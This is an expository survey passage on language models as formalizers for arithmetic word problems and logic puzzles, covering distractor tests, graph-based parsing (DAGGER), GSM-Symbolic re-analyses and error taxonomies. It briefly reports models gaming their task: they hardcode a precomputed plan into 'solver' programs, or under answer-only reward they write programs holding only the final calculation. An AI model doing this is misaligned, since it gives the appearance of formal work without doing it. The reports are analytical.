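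Code still did better than text on one simple kind of word problem, object counting. Each problem lists possessions, such as two potatoes, a cauliflower and three fridges, and asks how many vegetables there are. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 56.0 per cent right in text, 82.8 in Python and 86.4 in Z3. Gao and colleagues had found a similar pattern with Codex, which scored 73.0 per cent with a chain of thought and 96.7 with programs. The wording is plain and the difficulty is keeping count, so one would expect a solver to help. But the advantage disappears with stronger models. GPT-4o scored 95.6 per cent in text, and QwQ-32B scored 100.

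### Scheduling and logic puzzles

If arithmetic has become too easy for a solver to make much difference, a solver should help more on problems that need a long search. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, using 100 examples from each of four sets of constraint satisfaction problems. These problems require giving every unknown a value without breaking any of the stated conditions.

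Three of the sets involve planning. A calendar problem might be to schedule a one-hour meeting between 9:00 and 17:00, given the times when James and John are busy. A trip problem fixes the number of days in each city and lists the direct flights between them. A meeting problem gives travel times across San Francisco and the hours when each friend is available. The fourth set consists of zebra puzzles.

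Even a small trip-planning problem can be awkward to formalize. In one example, a 7-day trip has to include 4 days in Madrid, 3 in Dublin and 2 in Tallinn. These add up to 9 days, and the plan works only because a day spent travelling between two cities counts for both. If the parser omits this convention, the conditions it produces will have no solution.

Amonkar and colleagues tested four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini on its high setting, and GPT-5) and two non-reasoning models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). Each model used three separate methods, which were answering directly, writing a Python program, and writing code for the Z3 solver. The prompt included one example showing the answer format, but no sample program. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times, but it could not revise a direct answer. For the planning problems,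 any plan that satisfied all the conditions counted as correct, even if it differed from the reference answer.

Formalizing was less accurate than direct prompting in 12 of the 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a problem set, and in 4 of the 8 pairings for the other models. The total is 16 of 24, although the paper's abstract gives it as 15. Direct prompting was consistently more accurate on trip planning. On meeting planning, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 did better with code. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-32B, also did better as a formalizer. Models that did well with one method generally did well with the other.

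The count is limited evidence because narrow and large wins count equally, and with only 100 problems in each set, a difference of a few points could be chance. But the formal route still lost most of the comparisons with reasoning models, even with the advantage of up to five revisions.

Python beat Z3 in 15 of the 24 pairings, which is surprising because Z3 does the search itself. Amonkar and colleagues point out that models are trained on far more Python than Z3. For these models, the amount of training data in a language seems to have mattered more than how well the language suited the task.

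They also expected formalizing to hold up better on complex problems. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, but the description a parser has to write grows only in proportion to the text. However, accuracy fell steeply with both methods as complexity increased. For Python with revisions, in 10 of 12 pairings, accuracy on the 20% of problems with the most conditions was less than half of that on the 20% with the fewest. That count excludes calendar scheduling, the easiest set.

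### What went wrong in the formal versions

Revision fixed most of the crashes and most of the programs that found no plan, but it could not fix programs that returned a wrong plan.

Amonkar and colleagues read 80 failed cases from Qwen3 and GPT-5, five for each combination of model, language and problem set. They sorted the errors of meaning into conditions the program left out, conditions it stated wrongly, and mistakes in defining or calling the solver. Most of the errors, including 95 per cent of Qwen3's, were wrongly stated conditions. One program, for example, treated a start time as an end time. In their conclusion, Amonkar and colleagues attribute the failures to "missing constraints and erroneous logic", but they counted far fewer missing conditions than wrong ones.

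A safeguard that searches for numbers missing from the code would catch some omissions, but not a start time entered as an end time.

The reasoning models usually wrote fewer tokens when they formalized a problem than when they answered it directly, except for Qwen3 on zebra puzzles. But much of what they wrote was not about formalizing. Amonkar and colleagues classified 160 chains of thought from Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's and fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's were mainly about code. In many of the others, the model searched for the plan itself, which is the solver's job, before writing the program. These solver-like chains used on average more than 1.5 times as many tokens as those about code.

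Sometimes the model then wrote its own plan into the program and left out the conditions and the search. Such a program only prints an answer the model had already worked out. Amonkar and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards reasoning models for reaching solutions. They also prompted the models to "solve the following problem" and to reason about a method before writing any code, which may have contributed.

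### How much of this applies to arithmetic

Word problems require far less search than scheduling and logic problems. A puzzle with ten unknowns that can each take ten values has ten billion possible combinations, whereas a word problem with ten unknown quantities usually needs about ten calculations, each following from the one before. A solver therefore saves the model less work on word problems. Since it gave reasoning models no advantage on most of the scheduling and logic sets, it is unlikely to give them a large one on school problems. Jiang and colleagues' GSM8K scores support this conclusion.

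The low accuracy on complex puzzles probably doesn't carry over to arithmetic word problems. A trip-planning problem or a zebra puzzle can have many conditions that must all be right at once, while the problems in MathWorld's corpus average about three clauses. QwQ-32B scored 96.7 per cent on GSM8K, which shows that a good model can write correct programs for most arithmetic word problems. The parser has more chances to make a mistake on a longer problem, but direct prompting also has to get every step right.

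The type of error is more likely to carry over. Putting a start time where an end time belongs is much like Codex swapping senders and recipients in MathWorld, and better search would not help with either.

Solver-like behaviour may be even more common in arithmetic, because a reasoning model can solve a short word problem in a few lines before it starts on the program. QwQ-32B scored almost the same with text and Python, but if it had already found the answer when it wrote the code, the same reasoning would have produced both scores, and their closeness would be weak evidence of how well it parses.

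## Testing with irrelevant or altered numbers

Most school word problems contain only the numbers needed for the answer, so a model can score well on the standard test sets by combining all the numbers in a plausible way, without tracking what each one refers to. To find out how much a method depends on this shortcut, researchers add distractors (quantities or events that do not affect the answer) or change the numbers while keeping the wording.

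### How a graph can set a number aside

In one problem used by Al Nazi and colleagues, Jean has 30 lollipops, eats 2 and packs the rest into bags of 2, which makes 14 bags. The version with distractors adds that a store was selling 50 more lollipops, that Jean's younger sister has 18, and that her friend Mimi eats 3 a day.

In MathWorld, the sister's 18 lollipops would go in a separate container that the solver never reaches, so the parser could record them without determining whether they are relevant.

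A chain of thought has no such place for an unused number. The model can skip the number or label it irrelevant, but nothing prevents a later step from using it. When Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, answered in prose, it labeled Mimi's 3 lollipops irrelevant but added the sister's 18 and the store's 50 to Jean's own, and got 48 bags.

Al Nazi and colleagues used three kinds of distractor, and MathWorld's notation does not suit them equally well.

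| Kind of distractor | Example | What MathWorld could record |
|---|---|---|
| Related entity | Jean's sister has 18 lollipops | A container with a different label |
| Orthogonal attribute | A game of tag took 1 hour, in a problem about the number of players | A container with a different entity, time |
| Null-effect event | A friend wanted to buy 3 dozen eggs but didn't | Nothing, because the notation has no negation |

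In the egg example, the parser has to recognise that no sale took place and write no transfer. If it writes one anyway, the solver will include it. An event that is later undone is easier to handle. Suppose Nafisa has 20 chocolates, gives a friend 5, eats 8, and gets the 5 back. The transfers give 20 − 5 − 8 + 5 = 12, the same as if the friend had never been involved.

Other distractors are rules that don't apply. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of Tina, who works 10 hours a day and would lose 2 dollars for transport on any shift shorter than 4 hours. MathWorld cannot express "shorter than 4 hours", so the parser would have to check the condition itself. Z3 could take the rule as written and check the condition.

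Yang and colleagues also point out that many earlier distractors are too easy to spot, such as the humidity in a pet shop when the question is about cats. A better one gives the number of slices in a medium pizza when Albert has bought only large and small ones.

### How DAGGER works

Al Nazi and colleagues built their test set, DistractMath-BN, from the 250 Bangla problems in MGSM and 1,000 in MSVAMP, a multilingual version of SVAMP. A language model proposed sentences to insert, leaving the original text unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then checked that the answer was still the same, and a native Bangla speaker with mathematical training reviewed the result. The finished set has 3,685 problems, averaging about 2.7 distractors each.

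DAGGER's parser writes a computation graph, so it chooses the operations itself. Each number and each operation gets a node, which has a readable label and a flag that is true if the node is a distractor. For Jean's problem, the trained model wrote ten nodes:

- three numbers to use: 30 lollipops, 2 eaten and 2 per bag
- three numbers flagged as distractors: the store's 50, the sister's 18 and Mimi's 3
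- four steps: subtract, divide, round down and return the result

An ordinary program starts at the final node and works backwards. Rounding down requires the result of the division, which requires the bag size and the result of the subtraction. The program follows these dependencies until it reaches plain numbers, and it never visits the three distractors.

In Al Nazi and colleagues' pseudo-code, the program computes the result from the operations and their inputs and ignores the distractor flags. If the model flagged the sister's lollipops as a distractor but also added them to Jean's, the program would still count them. A developer could catch such errors by rejecting any graph whose flags disagree with the nodes the program visits.

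Training had two stages. First, GPT-4.1 wrote graphs for existing problems, and Al Nazi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 on 3,000 that gave the right answer. They added no distractors to this training data, which averaged only 0.21 per problem. They then used reinforcement learning on 3,000 questions, with the model writing eight graphs for each. The reward for a graph was:

R = 0.5 × (valid format) + 0.5 × (runs successfully) + 1 × (right answer)

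Each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, so the maximum is 2. A valid graph must have at least three nodes, which stops the model from putting its answer in a single node. A graph that runs but gives the wrong number still scores 1. The flags don't affect the reward, so a wrong flag isn't penalized if the answer is right.

When Mellgren and colleagues rewarded right answers, their model came to write Prolog programs that contained only the last calculation. Here, the average graph grew slightly during reinforcement learning, from 7.74 to 7.84 nodes, so the model does not seem to have taken that shortcut. Without the fine-tuning stage, the 12B model scored 48.4 per cent on the MGSM problems with distractors, compared with 64.0 per cent with it.

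### DAGGER's results

The overall scores below are weighted by the number of problems, and about three quarters of the problems have distractors.

| | MGSM | MGSM with distractors | MSVAMP | MSVAMP with distractors | Overall | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, chain of thought | 76.8% | 54.3% | 72.3% | 48.7% | 55.7% | about 600 |
| Gemma 3 12B, graphs, no training | 60.4% | 47.7% | 74.2% | 61.1% | 61.7% | 316 |
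| Gemma 3 12B, graphs, trained | 78.4% | 64.0% | 78.8% | 66.8% | 69.4% | 359 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning model | 88.0% | 70.5% | 81.1% | 66.9% | 71.4% | 3,128 |

With graphs and training, Gemma came within 2 points of Qwen3-8B while generating 89 per cent fewer tokens. This reduction is DAGGER's strongest result, and would matter to anyone running many problems on limited hardware.

The claim about robustness is weaker. Al Nazi and colleagues measure robustness by how far accuracy falls when they add distractors. The trained model lost 14.4 points on MGSM and 12.0 on MSVAMP, while Qwen3-8B lost 17.5 and 14.2. But Qwen3-8B started higher, and on the problems with distractors it still led by 6.5 points on MGSM and tied on MSVAMP.

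Qwen3-8B was also limited to 7,168 tokens of output, and in one printed example it reached the limit without giving an answer. Al Nazi and colleagues attribute this partly to the distractors, but most of the reasoning they print is about a Bangla sentence that seems to contradict an earlier one about how far a man walks on weekdays. A higher limit might have raised the model's score.

The training also did not make the 12B model more robust. Before training, its accuracy with graphs fell by 12.7 and 13.1 points when distractors were added, about the same as afterwards. Training raised accuracy on problems with and without distractors by similar amounts, so the resistance to distractors must have come from the graph format or the prompt.

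Differences between the prompts could explain much of the difference in results. The graph prompt defines the distractor flag and includes a worked example with three flagged numbers. The chain-of-thought prompt has five worked examples in which every number is needed, and it does not mention irrelevant information. The comparison would be fairer if the chain-of-thought prompt also asked the model to list irrelevant numbers in prose, much as the I3C prompts did in Piehl and colleagues' tests.

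Al Nazi and colleagues isolated the effect of the flags by fine-tuning the 12B model with and without them, leaving out reinforcement learning. On MSVAMP with distractors, removing the flags lowered accuracy from 65.4 to 60.4 per cent, while on the original problems it made almost no difference (76.8 against 76.2). As the program ignores the flags, the 5 points must come from their effect on what the model writes. The model probably chooses better operations after labelling each number as relevant or not, in which case the flags would work like a very short chain of thought.

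Model size also mattered. The trained 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma scored only 47.3 per cent overall, and distractors lowered its score by 23.4 and 27.4 points. A graph format therefore does not prevent such losses when the model is too weak to write good graphs.

Across all the models, related-entity distractors caused the most errors. Some of those problems are arguably ambiguous. In one, Julia plays tag with 18 children on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, and the distractor is that 15 more children came to the field to play on Tuesday. The question is how many more children she played with on Monday than on Tuesday. The intended answer is still 8, but a reader could assume the 15 joined her game.

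### The same comparison with GPT-4.1

Al Nazi and colleagues also prompted GPT-4.1, without training it, in several formats on the problems with distractors.

| | Chain of thought | Python | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM with distractors | 64.9% | 56.0% | 69.2% |
| MSVAMP with distractors | 63.2% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

Python did worst, although 96.4 per cent of its programs for the MSVAMP problems ran. This suggests that formal output alone does not protect a model from distractors. A program can add the sister's lollipops to Jean's and return the wrong number without an error.

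The graph's leads over chain of thought on the Bangla problems are only 2 and 4 points, and could easily disappear with a different chain-of-thought prompt. On the original English MGSM problems, graphs scored 89.2 per cent and chain of thought 78.4. With three other chain-of-thought prompts, GPT-4.1 scored 80.0, 82.4 and 89.6 per cent. The best of these prompts, which contained instructions but no worked examples, removed the graph's lead. Al Nazi and colleagues report this and describe the comparison as specific to one prompt.

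### Irrelevant clauses in English

The best-known English test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. In a version called GSM-NoOp, they also added a clause that did not affect the answer. They reported that accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent and concluded that language models solve word problems by matching patterns.

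Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt it. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that was plausible but made no difference to the answer. They also wrote control versions to separate the effect of the distractor from that of longer text or an extra number. These are the scores for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, using a chain of thought:

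| Clause added to the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| A neutral remark without digits | 94.1% |
| A clause that requires one more step of calculation | 91.2% |
| A neutral remark containing the distractor's number | 89.8% |
| A plausible distractor | 78.0% |

The distractor lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, more than four times the drop caused by adding a step the model had to do. Extra text had almost no effect, and an extra number in a neutral remark lowered accuracy somewhat. Most of the drop came from a clause that looked like part of the calculation. The accuracy of Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, fell further, from 85.9 to 55.6 per cent.

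Qu and Gomes then looked for where in the model the error arises. They took problems that Llama solved with the neutral remark but failed with the distractor. They replaced the model's internal representation of the distractor version with that of the neutral version, one layer at a time. Up to layer 22 of 80, the replacement fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, it had only a tenth of that effect, because a wrong plan was already fixed by then.

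Their other experiments link the layers in between to choosing the operations, after the model has set aside names and story details and before it fills in the numbers. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads (components that pass information between words) in these layers corrected 51 per cent of the failures, compared with 19 per cent for a similar number of random heads elsewhere.

If distractors mainly disrupt the choice of operations, a situation graph like MathWorld's may handle them better than a computation graph like DAGGER's, because it leaves much of that choice to the solver, while DAGGER's parser makes all of it. Nobody appears to have tested this. A MathWorld parser still has to determine whether a clause describes a transfer, so a plausible distractor might lead it to write a wrong relation.

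### Changing only the numbers

The main version of GSM-Symbolic changes names and numbers without adding anything. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and reported that accuracy was consistently lower on the 5,000 variants than on the 100 original problems. One explanation is that the models had seen the originals in training.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the open models again. They argue that the 5,000 variants do not amount to 5,000 independent tests, since a model that misunderstands one problem will probably fail most of its 50 variants. Their statistical model therefore gives every template its own difficulty:

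log-odds of a right answer = difficulty of the template + effect of being a variant

They fitted this 2,000 times for each model, drawing a new sample of templates each time. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change between originals and variants, even without a correction for testing 20 models.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. To measure this, they summed the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a problem. Will's problem, with 83, 47 and 4, scores about 4.2. Multiplying each number by ten would raise the score to about 7.2. When they added this measure to the equation, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models. For those models, the drop may come more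 from harder arithmetic than from memorised problems.

The re-analysis shows that the original conclusion was too broad, but it does not show that the models were unaffected. With only 100 templates, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Długosz and colleagues also left irrelevant clauses out of the re-analysis.

Their next experiment is closer to the comparison between graphs and prose. They gave the eight affected models four new prompts, each with the same worked examples written in a different style:

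- plain prose, reworded
- prose under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution"
- a short Python function
- a Python function with the same three-part structure

The prose headings prompt the language model to write something like a small world model, listing the quantities and naming the unknown before it calculates. For gemma-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the drop remained significant with reworded prose but not with the headings. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the headings helped it keep track of what each number referred to.

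By contrast, the drop for Microsoft's phi-2 remained with both kinds of prose and disappeared with both kinds of code, which suggests that the model interpreted the problems correctly but handled the larger numbers poorly. With code, the effect of large numbers was no longer significant in any of the eight models. This fits the GSM-Hard results, where accuracy fell much less with programs than with chains of thought.

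For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of the four new prompts, including the simple rewording, so it is hard to credit the structure with the improvement in those cases. Structure can also do harm, as with Meta-Llama-3-8B, which became much less accurate with both prose prompts and often returned nothing. All the models had under 30 billion parameters and were already old by 2026, so these results are better evidence of how prompts can affect weak models than of how they affect current ones.

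### Puzzles made easy by a small change

Changing a number can also make a problem easier. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known logic puzzles and brainteasers to make the answers obvious. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour, and one can prove that they can't. In the easy version there are 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

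The models did worse on the easy versions. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6 per cent of the originals and 74.2 per cent of the easy ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8 and 62.9 per cent. In about a fifth of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a wrong answer that was almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle.

To test whether memorization caused the errors, Malek and colleagues retold 64 of the easy puzzles in new settings, such as football fans who change teams. o3's score rose from 75 to 80 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55 to 66 per cent. The logic was the same, so the familiar wording must have caused some of the errors.

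These puzzles aren't ordinary word problems, but they show a risk for the graph route too. A solver would use whatever numbers the graph contains, but the parser is usually a language model trained on the same web pages, and it could write down the constraints of the famous puzzle instead of the altered one. This is more likely if the parser also tries to solve the puzzle, because it can then reproduce an answer from its training data and write a graph to match.

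### Problems generated from logical forms

A test can also start from the formal structure and generate the text. MathGAP, which Opedal and others published in 2025, represents each solution as a tree. The question is at the root, and each intermediate fact follows from the facts below it. For example, "Bob has 12 apples" might follow from "Alice has 7 apples" and "Bob has 5 more apples than Alice". A program writes the problem by turning the facts at the ends of the branches into sentences. A problem with a deeper tree takes more steps to solve, but each step remains easy.

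This design provides problems that no model has memorised, each with a correct formal version. Researchers could therefore use it to test a parser as well as direct prompting.

Malek and colleagues extended MathGAP in two ways, and tested models on answering the questions, not on parsing them. They first added nine types of statement to the original four, such as "A and B switch the apples they have". In six of the nine, it matters who does what to whom. On problems with the new types included and trees up to 9 levels deep, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 55 per cent, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used without extended reasoning, solved 15 per cent. MathWorld's four relations do not include a swap either, so a parser for these problems would need a larger notation.

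The second extension added facts about irrelevant people, along with irrelevant sentences such as "A is very generous and enjoys sharing food with others". A problem counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

| Irrelevant people | Irrelevant sentences | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| 1 | 60 | 45% | 50% | 40% |
| 6 | 0 | 40% | 55% | 0% |
| 6 | 60 | 30% | 35% | 0% |

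Each score comes from about 20 problems, so a single problem changes it by about 5 points. The general decline is still clear, especially for GPT-4o. Malek and colleagues note that the models tracked the irrelevant people along with the relevant ones and sometimes missed essential statements among the irrelevant sentences.

One remark without digits did almost no harm in Qu and Gomes's test, but sixty evidently can do harm, perhaps because they make the text so long. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found something similar in logic puzzles, where a larger number of statements reduced models' efficiency more than anything else. The share of relevant statements had a weaker effect, and models were often most efficient when that share was middling.

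Parsing one clause at a time might help with this kind of irrelevant text. MathWorld's parser would write an empty entry for a remark about generosity, and a remark forty sentences back would not be in its input. The benefit would depend on how often sentences refer back to earlier ones.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and even Qu and Gomes's September 2026 study used models from 2024. Models from late 2026 are much better at mathematics, so the drops are probably smaller now, but none of these studies tested a model released in 2026.

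### Right answers with unnecessary steps

A model can also reach the right answer after working out things it didn't need. Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* by writing each problem as a logic program, a set of facts and rules. They ran the program to find the shortest proof of the answer, then compared the model's written steps with that proof and counted any extra steps as unnecessary. Adding even a few irrelevant statements on the same subject as the problem clearly lowered accuracy, and the models' proofs often included unnecessary steps that used irrelevant facts.

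MathWorld's solver mostly avoids calculations with irrelevant facts by working backwards from the unknown. A language model writing a chain of thought tends to work forwards from the facts, so when the question is about Jean, it can just as easily use a fact about her sister.

Training can reduce the detours without a separate solver. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, trained small Llama models to imitate A\*, a search method that always takes up the fact with the lowest value of:

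priority = cost so far + estimated cost to reach the goal

The evidence comes from logic proofs, not arithmetic. On the ProofWriter dataset, training raised a 3-billion-parameter model from almost no correct proofs to 93.5 per cent at best, with an efficiency score of 97.5 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model given only worked examples, got 79.6 per cent of proofs correct, with an efficiency score of 94.3 per cent. Rewarding only correct proofs gave the highest accuracy, while rewards based on A\* led to shorter proofs but somewhat lower accuracy.

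## Finding and classifying errors

Unnecessary steps add work without changing the answer, but other errors do change it. On the graph route, whether anyone notices such an error depends largely on the stage at which it occurs.

### Errors in the graph

Suppose Tom has 12 pens and gives Ann 5, and the question is how many Tom has now. A correct parse of the story has two lines:

- container(Tom, 12, pen, none, none)
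- transfer(Ann, Tom, 5, pen, none, none)

The recipient comes first in a transfer, so the equation is 12 − 5 = x1 and the answer is 7. Small changes to these lines produce four kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Example | Result | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed line | The transfer has five slots instead of six | No answer, or 12 if the program drops the line and carries on | An error message, if the program reports the bad line |
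| Incomplete graph | The container has no number for Tom's pens | No answer | The solver stops |
| Complete but unfaithful graph | The transfer has Tom as recipient and Ann as sender | 17 | None |
| Unfaithful graph, right answer | The transfer has Tom as sender and no recipient | 7 | None, until someone asks about Ann |

With the names swapped, the solver computes 12 + 5 = 17. The equation is consistent and 17 is a positive whole number, so a check for impossible values would not catch the mistake. If the problem had also included Ann's starting count of 3 pens, the swap would leave her with 3 − 5 = −2, and a program that solved for every unknown could report the impossible value.

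Because the answer is right, checking it alone doesn't reveal the missing recipient, as with Alice and Bob's apples. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues note in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) that scoring only the answers has the same weakness for formal translations of logic, constraint and planning problems. A tester can reduce this weakness by trying several questions on the same graph.

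Silent errors make up a growing share of failures as parsers improve, because better parsers write fewer malformed lines. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) classifies errors of meaning in more detail, drawing partly on a 2008 analysis of 604,000 incorrect translations that students made into logic. For example, students reversed the direction of a condition or used "and" where the sentence meant "if". A translation of several statements can also add an unsupported fact, omit a fact, or contradict itself.

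The same types of error occur in graphs. Comparing a graph's names and numbers with the text would reveal some inventions and omissions, but not a reversed arrow or a swapped transfer.

### Errors in direct prompting

A slightly longer story shows how a chain of thought goes wrong. Tom has 12 pens and Ann has 3. Tom gives Ann 5 and then buys 4 more, so he ends up with 11.

| Error | What the model writes | Answer | On the graph route |
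|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | 12 + 5 + 4 = 21 | 21 | Possible, if the parser swaps the names |
| Skipped step | 12 − 5 = 7 | 7 | Possible, if the parser loses a clause |
| Arithmetic slip | 12 − 5 = 6, and 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 | Not possible |
| Lost track of who holds what | 3 + 5 + 4 = 12 | 12 | Possible, if the parser writes the wrong name |

None of these produces an error message. A reader can find each one by checking the written steps, as long as the model used those steps to reach its answer.

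Containers make the last error less likely because the graph stores each person's pens separately. They also make the misreading easier to catch, since the swapped transfer leaves Ann with −2 pens. The chain of thought doesn't include Ann's total, so the negative number never appears there.

### Texts that are hard to parse

Opedal and colleagues describe two hard cases, one about a teacher's candies and one about Zack's marbles, that would be difficult for a parser in different ways. In the first, a teacher distributes 4 candies to 2 students who had none. Student A now has 2 more than student B, and the question is how many A has.

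The first sentence's 8 containers and 6 relations could come from giving the teacher, the pair of students, student A and student B one container each before the gift and one after. Two transfer arrows connect the teacher's containers and the pair's containers, and four part-whole arrows connect the individual students to the pair. The sentence mentions only two numbers, so the parser has to supply most of this structure.

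The graph's equations reduce to A + B = 4 and B + 2 = A, which give A = 3 and B = 1. Opedal and colleagues call the graph faithful and correct, but their recursive solver would fail on it, as it does on the chickens and rabbits problem. A correct parse would therefore look incomplete, and a developer might waste time trying to fix the parser.

In the problem where Zack gives 3 friends 20 marbles each and keeps 5, the parser has to create a container for his unstated starting total. If it does not, the graph has no reference variable and the solver returns nothing. If it creates the container but overlooks "each", the equation is x − 20 = 5, and the solver returns 25 instead of 65 with no warning.

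Opedal and colleagues suggest a new relation, "TransferEvenly", which would give the same amount to every container in a set. This would make Zack's graph easier to write. In a chain of thought, the model can multiply 3 by 20 and add 5 without first deciding how to represent the friends.

Parsers also have to supply common knowledge. Suppose a problem gives 2 litres of juice and asks how many 250-millilitre glasses it fills. The graph has one container in litres and another in millilitres, with no equation connecting them. Opedal and colleagues' version in first-order logic allows extra rules for converting units, but the graph doesn't include any. The solver would therefore return no answer, which at least shows that something is missing. A parser could make the problem solvable by adding the conversion, but it could also add something false, as models did with the legal texts in *Know Your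 Limits*.

Mistakes in resolving references between sentences are less likely to produce a visible failure. In the original wording of Will's problem, he had 83 dollars and spent 47 "bucks". If the parser records "buck" as the unit, the program finds no matching container and creates a new pair of containers for the transfer. The rate of 4 dollars per toy then connects to the only container in dollars, which still holds 83, and the program returns 83 / 4 = 20.75 toys. If Will had started with 84 dollars, the same mistake would have given 21 toys, which is a plausible answer.

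Models make similar errors with pronouns. Vendrow and colleagues gave models a sentence saying that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. Models of this kind serve as parsers, and misreading a pronoun in a word problem puts a quantity in the wrong container.

### Simple problems that models still get wrong

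Researchers have to remove faulty questions before they can measure how often direct prompting fails on easy problems. In one GSM8K problem, the number of stalls of cows changes from ten to twenty between one sentence and the next. In one SVAMP problem, someone has 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags there are, but the official answer is 2.

Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the official one. They corrected the official answer if that was the only error, and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They removed 26 and corrected 1 of 300 GSM8K questions, and removed 27 and corrected 3 of 300 SVAMP questions. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks. The method misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with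 the official answer.

Across 24 models, the cleaning lowered the average number of errors from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K. About half of the apparent errors on GSM8K were therefore real. These are some of the error counts on the cleaned sets:

| Model | SVAMP (273 questions) | GSM8K (274 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1 | 1 |
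| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 6 | 7 |
| Mistral Small | 11 | 19 |

No model was perfect on GSM8K. Two were perfect on SVAMP, and many were on the three simplest arithmetic sets.

Some failures followed a pattern. In one problem, a school has 67 classrooms of 66 students, and each bus has 6 seats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's June version correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then wrote that the result had to be rounded up and answered 738. It had applied a rule for bus problems that leave a remainder. Vendrow and colleagues generated similar problems and found that the model made this mistake about 20 per cent of the time when the answer was a prime number. MathWorld's solver would return 737, since its notation has no rounding. A parser that writes Python could still write the same mistake into its program.

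The other pattern appeared in reading comprehension, where three models named the first of two events more than 85 per cent of the time when asked which happened second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote down the correct order before choosing the wrong event. In the graph-based method, the equivalent mistake would be a correct graph with the wrong reference variable.

These results are from January 2025. Newer models are much stronger, but they made some errors even on elementary tasks in Kelly and colleagues' 2026 exam.

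Formal test sets also need checking. Vaccarino and colleagues found that half of the 6,172 problems in one part of a planning test set did not match their own reference translations.

### Returning error messages to the parser

The easiest check is to run the parser's output and send any error message back for another attempt. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) reports that revision cut syntax errors from 360 to 18 in logic programs written by language models. The number of programs that ran but gave a wrong result rose slightly, probably because the syntax errors had been hiding other mistakes. *CrypFormBench* (2026) similarly found that models writing formal descriptions of cryptographic schemes could usually repair faults that the compiler reported, but had trouble with code that compiled but stated the wrong property.

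The benefit of repair depends on how many failures produce an error message. When Vaccarino and colleagues repaired only the translations that failed to run, accuracy rose by 10.7 points on constraint problems, where such failures were common. It barely changed on logic and planning problems, where nearly all the wrong translations ran.

Formal mathematics offers the most detailed evidence, because the proof-checking language Lean rejects any statement that breaks its rules. A statement that compiles can still be a different theorem from the textbook's. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5.2 agent translate 227 university-level statements into Lean, with and without compiler messages. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. In a separate sample, this rule matched the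 majority verdict of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

Averaged over the agent's other tools, compiler messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points and the share accepted as faithful by 27.2 points. The remaining 22.1 points were translations that compiled but were not accepted as faithful. These results do not show that feedback repairs only syntax. In many cases the model had probably understood the statement and needed help only with Lean.

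But the messages do not show whether the translation has the right meaning, so repeated repairs can lead to a valid statement of the wrong thing. One textbook statement was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's translation compiled but was false, because Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. Under that definition, a set containing only the zero matrix is closed under products and inverses but does not contain the identity.

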